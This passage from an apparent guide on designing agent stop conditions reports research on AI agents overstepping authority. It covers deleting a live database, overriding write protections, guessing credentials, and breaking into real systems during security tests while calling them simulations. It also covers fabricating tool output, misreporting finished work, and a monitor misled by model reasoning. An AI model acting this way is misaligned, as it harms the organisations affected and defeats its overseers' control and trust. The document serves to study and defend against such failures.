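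Planning before acting made agents much less likely to continue with impossible tasks. One model planned the task and had to identify the necessary capabilities before any tool call, and a second model carried it out. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when working alone, but pairs that used it as the planner continued on 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the second model. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, the rate fell from 23.5% to between 12.6% and 17.5%. These figures cover only impossible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily would also score well.

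The insurer can get much of this benefit without a second model. It already knows that every claim needs a policy lookup, so the harness can check that the lookup tool is available before the run starts.

### Recognising useless results but searching on

An agent may keep using a tool even when it recognises that the tool isn't helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured agents' judgement and behaviour separately. Their agents answered questions that required two facts from a small collection of paragraphs, using at most eight actions. The researchers simulated a broken search tool by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs the tool never worked. In others it recovered after one to three failures, or broke down from the third result on, so neither giving up immediately nor searching to the end was always right.

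To learn what the agent thought of each result, the researchers asked a copy of it for a one-word verdict, useful or useless. The original agent never saw the question, so the question didn't affect its behaviour.

The study covered seven agents: four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a small model trained specifically to search, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most are small by current standards, and the study ran fewer of its tests on the two Claude models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

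The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave up searching on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and gave up on one. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without intervention, partly based its decision to stop on the accumulated evidence.

Giving up in this study meant answering from memory, which a claims agent shouldn't do. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. That helps in a quiz where a blank answer scores nothing, but an insurer can't settle claims with guesses that are wrong 60% of the time. The study shows how to get an agent to stop using a failing tool, and a claims agent should then halt and hand the claim to a person.

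The researchers tried several ways to make the agents leave the broken tool.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed; Qwen3-8B gave up earlier, whatever the evidence |
| A stated limit on actions | The three smallest open models mostly waited until the last action |
| A written rule to stop after five useless results in a row | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in part |
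| A backup search tool | Two Qwen3 models usually switched early; Llama-3.1-8B rarely did |
| Harness disables the failing tool after five useless results | Nearly all runs moved to the backup |
| Harness allows only a final answer after five useless results | Every model answered more questions correctly when the tool never worked |

When Qwen3-8B was given permission to stop, it often stopped too early. On questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Bouke cites more favourable evidence from a benchmark of coding tasks with contradictory requirements, in which an option to abort cut cheating from 54% to 9%. Agents need a legitimate way to stop, but a weak model may use it at the wrong time.

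The backup tool was an intact copy of the same collection, and the prompt suggested using it when the main search didn't help. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had tried the backup on only 17% of questions. It answered 5% of questions correctly with the main tool broken, compared with 50% when the tool worked. Disabling the broken tool after five useless results raised the share of questions on which the model ever tried the backup from 33% to 91%, and the share it answered correctly from 5% to 22%. By the time the tool was disabled, the model had used most of its eight actions.

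The limit of five suited an experiment in which tools recovered after at most three failures. In another test, where the tool recovered after five failures, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20% under the enforced limit because the harness stopped retrying just before the tool recovered. An insurer should therefore set the limit from the tool's outage history.

Results that are on the right topic but lack the necessary facts are harder to recognise as useless. When the researchers used such pages, models classified them as useless only 76–97% of the time. Last year's policy schedule poses the same problem because it has the right customer and address but the wrong year. The claims agent's harness should check the policy number and dates instead of asking the model whether the document looks useful.

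### What developers report about current models

AI developers publish some relevant tests in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists invented inputs among the failures that the company tracks. One of Anthropic's tests uses prompts that call for an unavailable tool. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of them, and Anthropic reported 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

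Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model misrepresents files and tool outputs less than its predecessors did, and less often claims to have finished work it hasn't. These results are comparative scores, so they can't be read as failure rates. According to the card, the model's final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.18% of training runs, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments. Most training runs presumably had working tools, so the rate with a broken tool could be much higher.

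In one test in the card, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training tasks that had rewarded it, and has since removed about half of its computer-use training environments until it can fix them. It also says its main behavioural audit doesn't cover impossible tasks well enough.

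*GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did something users would strongly object to in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. This figure is broader still, because it covers both made-up research results and quite different behaviour, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

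An unofficial page, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), collects user complaints that the model invented tool output after part of a batch of calls was cancelled or appeared to return nothing. The complaints don't show how often this happens. Still, harness developers should make every call return an explicit result, even if it is only "cancelled" or "no response", so that the model never has to infer a missing one.

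### The stop condition for the policy lookup

The claims agent's rule has to settle all of this before the database fails. The times and limits below are illustrative.

1. The agent needs a policy record before it recommends paying, reducing or rejecting a claim, issues a payment, or tells the customer what the policy covers. The record must come from the policy database, carry the customer's policy number, and show the policy's status and cover on the date of the damage.
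2. If the lookup times out or returns a temporary error, the harness repeats the same call after one, three and ten minutes.
3. If the database answers "no policy found", the harness looks up a test policy. If that search also finds nothing, the harness treats the database as failing. Otherwise, it passes the answer to a claims handler to investigate.
4. If the database is still failing after the last retry, the harness may query the standby copy, provided that the copy has updated within the past hour. Policy schedules in the claim file, cached records, earlier letters and the customer's own statements don't count as substitutes.
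5. If neither source returns the record, the harness disables the recommendation and payment tools for this claim. The agent reports which lookups failed and when, what it has finished, and what is still missing.
6. During the stop, the agent may assess the photographs and the invoice and save its findings as a draft.
7. The stop clears when the database or an up-to-date standby copy returns the record, or when an employee reads the record in the database and enters it in the claim. Approving the amount doesn't clear the stop, and it never expires.

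In the second burst-pipe claim, the lookup fails four times and the standby copy is down too. The agent does not treat last year's schedule as proof of cover. It sends the handler a note: "I could not confirm that the policy was in force on the date of the damage. The repair costs of €1,840 look reasonable. I have not deducted an excess, because the excess amount also comes from the policy. I need the policy record for that date to continue."

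The same outage will stop every other claim that needs a lookup. The harness should open one incident for the database and attach the waiting claims to it, so handlers don't receive hundreds of identical notes. When the database comes back, the harness fetches each missing record and lets the agent resume. For this claim, the record shows the policy lapsed in March, so the agent drafts a rejection for the handler to review.

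## When the next step lies outside the authorised scope

A claims agent can have every fact and tool it needs and still lack the authority to take the next step. Suppose repairs after a burst pipe cost €8,000, which is above the agent's €5,000 limit. Even if the amount is right, the agent has to stop until someone with the authority to do so raises the limit or takes over the claim.

### Writing the scope down

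The instruction "Settle household claims up to €5,000" is too vague for software to apply because it doesn't specify whether the agent may pay a builder directly, whether the limit covers each payment or the whole claim, or whether the agent may reopen last year's claim. A usable scope lists what the principal permits under a few fixed headings and excludes everything else.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates the gaps in an instruction to a model of access control from NIST, the US standards institute. In that model, whether a request is allowed depends on who is acting (the subject), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the object) and the setting (the environment). A claims agent also needs limits on amount and time.

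| Heading | What the insurer permits | Examples that fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Acting under the agent's own account | Using a handler's login or a password found in a file |
| Actions | Reading claim files and policy records, writing to the customer, drafting recommendations, paying after a handler's approval | Changing a policy, hiring a builder |
| Targets | Claims assigned to the agent by claim number; payments to the bank account on the policy record | The same customer's other claim; a new account number sent by email |
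| Amount | €5,000 per claim, counting earlier payments | Two payments of €4,000 for one burst pipe |
| Time | From assignment until the claim closes, up to 60 days | Reopening a closed claim |

The scope itself doesn't have to list the examples in the last column. If the insurer wrote only a list of prohibitions, the agent would be free to do anything the insurer had not thought of.

The harness can check most of these entries by comparing the arguments of a tool call with the listed values. The entries still need careful wording, because an agent with an €8,000 claim could stay within a limit that applies only to payments by recommending €4,990. The limit should therefore also apply to the repair estimate.

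Letters and emails are harder to check. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city and the ticket tier. A human annotator classed the extra details as outside the request, but the AI model that judged the run classed them as part of it. A scope that lets an agent send information should therefore list which details it may send. For example, the claims agent might be allowed to give a plumber the address and the claim number, but not the sum insured.

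### Access is not authority

Zhang and colleagues state the underlying principle when they write that an agent's ability to delete files "does not grant permission" to do so. PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026 because an agent could do far more than it was authorised to do. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), the company's founder reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the company's hosting provider.

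According to the AI Incident Database report *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an AI coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of halting to ask for help. The access token it used was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletions in the live system. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption. The company has since recovered the data.

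TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane emphasised the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. The provider's software asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and tokens had broad permissions. A written scope would have ruled out the deletion for two reasons, because the live system was not one of the task's targets and the token was meant for a different purpose. The credential mismatch was itself a reason to stop, since the agent had no authorised way to get valid credentials.

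When a tool refuses a request, an agent can't always tell whether something is broken or whether it has reached a limit on its access. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions from a chosen point, with an AI model playing the user and the tools. The three models they tested encountered a write-protected file that blocked their task. The models overrode the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of the 100 cases, often describing this as a routine repair.

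Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped overriding the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 cases. So an explicit rule helps a lot, but can't replace a check in the harness. When the harness refuses a payment of €8,000, it should return "outside scope: limit is €5,000 per claim" rather than "payment failed", which the model could mistake for an outage.

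### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed their authority. It describes each task in an *authorisation contract* with three parts: the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the instruction does not authorise. In one contract, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account. In the run the paper describes, the agent found the right fix but also published sensitive code in a forum reply.

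The researchers started with 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They expanded these to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The agent could finish every task within its authority, but no access control blocked the unauthorised action. A simulated user replied only when contacted. It agreed to proposals within the scope, refused those outside it and answered questions about what it wanted.

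Four models ran every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 configurations. Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Comparison | Runs outside authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm, or does not (91 pairs of tasks) | 17.9% or 20.8% |
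| Malicious text or ordinary pressure (87 pairs of tasks) | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. The tasks derive from known failures, and each puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions listed in each contract. The runs were also short, at most 35 turns.

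Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of completed tasks, so checking that a task is finished doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The gap between harmful and harmless actions was not statistically significant, so the prospect of direct harm did not reliably deter the agents.

Agents went wrong more often under ordinary pressure than in response to malicious text. The benchmark distinguishes 14 kinds of pressure, only two of them malicious, and the claims agent could easily meet several of the others. Its memory may hold an expired instruction from a storm week, when the limit was €7,000. The same customer may have a second claim next to the assigned one. The permitted way to verify an invoice may take ten steps, while a forbidden shortcut takes one. A builder with no authority over the agent may insist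 that everyone pays deposits in advance. End dates, claim numbers and a list of permitted actions remove some of the doubt in these cases.

The lower rate among agents that consulted the user is an association. It remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but they did not randomly assign which agents would ask. A boundary that is easy to notice might lead an agent both to ask and to hold back, in which case asking would itself have little effect. The simulated user also always replied and never changed its mind, whereas a real handler may be away or may say yes out of habit. The researchers call for studies with real people before anyone treats the difference as a benefit of asking.

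### What happens when an instruction leaves gaps

Ji and colleagues tested which missing details cause the most harm. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of software maintenance task, each with 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify the target, and how far a mistake would spread. The agents did not have to confirm their actions.

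The five combinations of model and harness acted on the wrong target or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8–67.8% is higher because it excludes runs in which the agent did not act. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so current leading models may do better.

Unclear targets lowered the success rate by far the most. When the instruction named the exact object, agents achieved the right result and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that figure was 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Vague wording about the action lowered the success rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

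The possible extent of the damage had little effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have reached a shared or live system. AuthorizationBench's comparison of harmful and harmless actions supports the same conclusion. An insurer therefore shouldn't expect its agent to become more careful as the sums grow, and has to specify the amounts in the scope.

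Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask about missing targets because someone can answer that question, whereas danger doesn't give them a question to ask. The harness also affects how often agents ask. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness but in only 10.5% in another, possibly because the first offered a dedicated way to ask. The claims agent's harness can also require a claim number in every call that changes something, so if a handler writes "pay the Berg claim" and two customers are called Berg, the agent has to ask which one.

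In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on harmless requests, using their OverEager benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied up, and the folder contains some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in the paper's example deleted the passwords.

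The researchers ran 76 hand-picked scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Removing that paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% for one model in Claude Code, and by 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points for two others. When the researchers varied other features at random across the full set of scenarios, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 points. A written scope seems to help, but the larger figures probably overstate how much.

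Permission settings made a bigger difference. The researchers describe OpenHands as asking before it continues. With the three models they compared across products, it overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs. The three more permissive products did so in 5.4–27.7%. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. In AuthorizationBench, however, it did about as badly as the other two harnesses. The settings may therefore matter more than the product, though the tasks also differed.

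A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.51% of benign coding tasks over 10,000 runs. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% only by coincidence, because *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to bring out the behaviour.

### When nobody states which systems are in scope

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model's legitimate task was to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

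Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the system was reachable. When researchers later questioned the model at points in the recorded run, it said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

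The researchers also replayed part of the run with altered evidence. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Further proof that the company was real left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A harness could likewise require a claims agent to name the scope entry that permits each payment, then check that entry.

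In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. In its reasoning, the model generally described the internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An agent's authorised scope should therefore not depend on its own view of whether an action is real or harmless.

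Researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when this was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message was three turns old. A limit stated once at the top of a long claim file may also become less effective, so the harness should repeat it just before any payment.

Having a way to end the task also mattered. After the test environment shut down its target, one internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system. When researchers replayed the run and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up unprompted, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke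 into an outside system.

These models ran without their usual safeguards and had been instructed to attack a target, so Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, run by software designed to provoke severely harmful actions. Claude Opus 5 took such an action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

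### The pressure to ask less

Users report agents overstepping far more often than asking unnecessary questions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or running models at home. They found 6,623 reports of failures in 4,367 posts. Agents went beyond the task in 498 of these reports, took a consequential step without asking in 276, and asked when they should have continued in only 81.

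These counts don't show how common each failure is. People choose what to post, and a deleted database is more interesting to post about than a needless question. The researchers also set their automatic classifier to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. When they showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the share who had encountered each one was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

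Unnecessary questions bother people enough to influence how developers train models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second skipped those exercises and lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

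A precise scope reduces both problems. If the insurer has authorised the agent to read every document in an assigned claim, the agent has no reason to ask before opening one.

### Who may widen the scope

The handler who reviews the €8,000 payment can approve it, but only the insurer or a manager it has authorised can raise the agent's limit. The handler's own limit may also be €5,000, or the insurer may not want the same person to set a limit and approve payments under it. If the review screen shows only the invoice and the amount, the handler may approve the payment without realising that it exceeds the agent's limit.

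The harness should send the manager a separate question: "Claim 4417 is estimated at €8,000, which is above the agent's €5,000 limit. May the agent settle it, or should a handler take over?" The answer should state what changes, for which claim and until when, and the harness should record who gave it. An extension for one claim doesn't raise the limit for the next. If the manager grants the same extension every week, the insurer should change the written scope instead.

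Nothing the agent reads while working can widen its scope. If a customer writes that a colleague has already agreed to €8,000, the agent can only pass the message on to the manager, even if the claim is true. This is why AuthorizationBench includes forged policies and approvals among its malicious texts. An agent that delegates part of a task to another agent can't pass on more authority than it has. Narrowing the scope carries much less risk, so any handler should be able to do it.

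A question doesn't authorise the agent to make changes either. Lim and Neo also tested conversations in which the user asked only how or why something worked, and Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100. If a handler asks why the agent deducted the excess, the agent should explain the deduction and leave the draft as it is.

### When a breach comes to light afterwards

Suppose the harness checks each payment against the limit but fails to add up earlier ones. The agent pays €3,000 for a floor on Monday and €2,400 for kitchen units on Thursday. On Friday, while summarising the claim, it finds that the total of €5,400 exceeds its limit. It should then do the following:

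1. Stop all work on the claim, including any scheduled messages or payments.
2. Preserve the record. The agent deletes and rewrites nothing, even drafts that now look wrong.
3. Report to the manager who controls the limit what it did and when, which entry it exceeded, and what may still be under way.
4. Leave the repair to the people responsible, unless the scope already permits that particular repair.

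The last step is the hardest for a system built to finish tasks. The agent could write to the customer and ask for €400 back, but reclaiming money is outside its authorised scope. The customer may also be entitled to the full €5,400, in which case the manager can approve the excess afterwards. The insurer can authorise some corrections in advance, such as cancelling a transfer that the bank has not yet accepted.

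Lim and Neo describe an agent that used a colleague's account to submit a code change. The user objected to this and asked whether the agent could withdraw the change or should leave that to the user. Withdrawing it required using the colleague's account again, and the agent did so without asking, which made the original breach worse.

The manager should receive the harness's log of calls along with the agent's explanation, because an agent's own account of a breach can mislead. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought they were closer to operational failures, since the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. The models' reasoning could also mislead monitoring software.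 One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results.

One breach is also a reason to look for others. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million found no further cases of similar severity. The company notified everyone affected and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. The insurer should likewise check every claim on which the agent has made more than one payment, because the harness did not add up those payments either.

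## When a recommendation is not supported by the evidence

An agent can have working tools, stay within its scope and still recommend something its evidence doesn't support. In another water claim, a kitchen ceiling has come down and the repairs cost €2,300. The policy was in force and covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. The customer writes that a pipe burst overnight, but the insurer requires evidence of the cause from someone else. The plumber reported damp timber and a new pipe joint, but not how long the old joint had leaked. The agent drafts: "Pay €2,100. The plumber confirmed a sudden burst." The payment depends on the burst being sudden, which the plumber's report doesn't establish.

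### Five faults to look for

Asking whether a draft is "well supported" invites a vague answer. A check works better if it looks for specific faults.

| Fault | Example from the claims agent | What clears the stop |
|---|---|---|
| No source | The draft describes the cover, but the log shows no policy lookup | The policy record |
| The source doesn't contain the claim | The plumber's report doesn't mention a sudden burst | A statement from the plumber about the cause |
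| The source is out of date or about another case | The invoice is for the flat upstairs | The right document |
| Sources conflict | The customer dates the leak to 3 May, but the plumber first came on 28 April | New evidence, or a decision by an entitled person |
| The conclusion goes further than the evidence | Photographs show six damaged boards, and the draft pays for the whole floor | More evidence, or a narrower conclusion |

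*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses similar categories. It classes a cited claim as supported, partly supported or contradicted, with separate verdicts for insufficient material and a missing citation. A claim doesn't count as contradicted just because its source couldn't be obtained. Similarly, in the ceiling claim, a lack of evidence for a sudden burst isn't evidence of a slow leak, so the agent shouldn't recommend rejection either.

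Partial support is common and easy to overlook. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models could support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims they accompanied. Most of the other claims with quotations had partial support. In one type of failure, an "unsupported addition", the quotation establishes only some of the statements in the claim. "The plumber replaced the joint after a sudden burst" has this fault because the report supports only the statement that the plumber replaced the joint.

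### Checking a claim against its source

The check goes through the draft one claim at a time. Software can do much of the work, but some steps need judgement.

| Step | What software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the draft into separate claims | Require fixed entries, such as cover, cause and cost | Which other claims matter to the outcome |
| 2. Attach a document and an exact passage to each claim | Reject a claim that has none | – |
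| 3. Confirm that the agent opened the document and that the passage is in it | Search the log and the stored copy | – |
| 4. Confirm that the document applies to this case | Compare names, policy numbers and dates | Whether a photograph shows this kitchen |
| 5. Compare the passage with the claim | Compare figures, and use a second model to flag doubtful matches | Whether the wording supports the whole claim |
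| 6. Look for evidence against the claim | Compare dates and amounts across the file | Which source to believe |
| 7. Decide whether the claims together justify the recommendation | Redo the arithmetic and check that no required claim is missing | Whether the conclusion follows |

If a claim fails a step, the agent must fix or remove it. If the recommendation depends on that claim, the agent must withhold the recommendation. The draft's ceiling claim passes the first four steps but fails the fifth.

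*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that the record should show which sources support each claim and how, as well as the agent's actions. If the harness saves the passages from the second step with the draft, the handler can open the relevant line of the plumber's report without rereading the file.

The last step has to cover every required claim. *HALT* (2026), a method for deciding when a search agent has enough evidence, normally stops the search only when the evidence covers every fact the question requires. A looser rule that needed only one match would have stopped the search after the first round on 73%, 77% and 42% of questions in three benchmarks. In the ceiling claim, the policy record alone would satisfy the looser rule, even though it proves only that the claimant has cover, not what caused the damage.

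When a passage doesn't support a claim, another document in the file might. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that simple word matching ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But word matching can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, so their system checks the new passage before changing the citation. In real output, most of the truly unsupported claims had no better source among the documents provided, so an agent that keeps looking for a citation to fit its sentence usually won't find one.

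### What audits of citations have found

Much of the evidence on citations comes from studies of deep research agents, which search the web and write reports with references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. Software can catch these at the third step of the check.

A real and relevant source may still not support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39–77% of citations passed a fact check. The fact-check figures may be somewhat too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and some of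 those sentences may not have been meant to rest on that source.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links remained just as relevant. A claims agent that lacks support for a recommendation therefore needs the specific missing document, and collecting more related documents may do harm.

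Other audits found quite different rates. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations in answers to open biomedical questions and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. For *DealsFlow* (2026), a system for screening start-up investments that requires evidence for its claims, two human reviewers found full support for 84.2% of its 240 cited claims. Even so, 14 of its 20 reports needed correcting, most often because a claim was overstated or only partly supported.

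The rates also depend on who or what does the checking. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on the same text, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Much of the difference arose because the strict checkers rejected sound citations. The checkers also often flagged different citations. When one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time.

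Replacing the checker with a person doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an AI judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. But in *DeepFact* (2026), experts with doctoral-level training who checked difficult claims in their own fields were right only 60.8% of the time. An insurer should therefore design its recommendations so that most of the claims in them rest on dates, amounts and policy fields, which software can compare, and the handler checks only the few that need reading.

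### Making an agent qualify its conclusions

A draft can cite every source correctly and still draw too strong a conclusion, or hide a change in how the agent did the work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) added reviews in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex examines its own work to catch both problems.

Before the agent carries out a plan, an ambiguity review checks for important choices that the user left open. Before the agent reports its results, an adjustment review compares what it did with the original plan and checks whether any change needs further tests, disclosure or the user's approval. A result review then checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The agent has to inspect the underlying code and records, because a summary or a good score could hide a problem.

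The researchers ran five research tasks once with the reviews and once without. In one task, Codex had to check a live connection to an outside service. All four checks passed, and without the reviews it reported success. With the reviews, the result review found that the response had come from a stored copy rather than a live request, so Codex reported the connection as unverified. In another task, Codex compared two training methods after trying one setting for the first and 99 for the second. With the reviews, it still chose the better-scoring setup but disclosed that the unequal search could explain the gain.

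With the reviews, Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks. But the researchers had based these tasks on known failures, and one run of each can't show how often the reviews would help. The reviews also combined written checklists with a tool that organises evidence from the agent's records, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

False alarms are also a concern. In a separate test, models judged whether records of real coding sessions contained a decision that the agent should disclose. With the evidence tool, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that contained such a decision, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the sessions without one, but caught just 54% of the sessions with one. When models missed a problem in the two tests based on program code, they had usually seen the evidence they needed, so better retrieval alone wouldn't have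 been enough.

For the claims agent, the adjustment review should catch a draft that prices the floor from a standard list because the invoice was unreadable. The result review should catch the "sudden burst". Both reviews need narrow questions, such as "Did you replace any required document?", or handlers will get too many warnings to read.

### How often models hold back by themselves

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A typical question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented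 the missing fact and gave a firm answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to indicate this in their answers. *AbstentionBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to current models.

The newer *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 questions that each required two to five steps, one of which was impossible. Even the best model recognised the impossible step and declined to answer on only 42.9% of questions.

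| Why the step is impossible | Questions on which models held back for the right reason |
|---|---|
| It rests on a false statement | 17.1–59.0% |
| Nobody knows the answer | 11.0–27.4% |
| The question lacks necessary details | 1.2–11.6% |

All ten models did worst on missing details, the kind of gap found in the ceiling claim. They also did worse when the impossible step came at the start or in the middle than at the end, because plausible later steps can hide an earlier gap. In the claims agent's draft, the cause of the leak comes before the repair costs and the excess, and a correct final calculation can make the whole draft look sound.

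Access to a search tool made nine of the ten models less likely to correctly decline to answer. Depending on the model, search reversed 20.4–67.3% of the correct refusals given without it and turned only 4.2–16.9% of the other responses into correct refusals. When models declined, they gave the right reason in 84.7–98.4% of cases, so their main difficulty was deciding not to answer.

Xie and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and didn't tell them they could decline. A claims agent with clear instructions should do better, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped. Even so, the harness should reject any draft without evidence of the cause.

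### Answering only above a threshold

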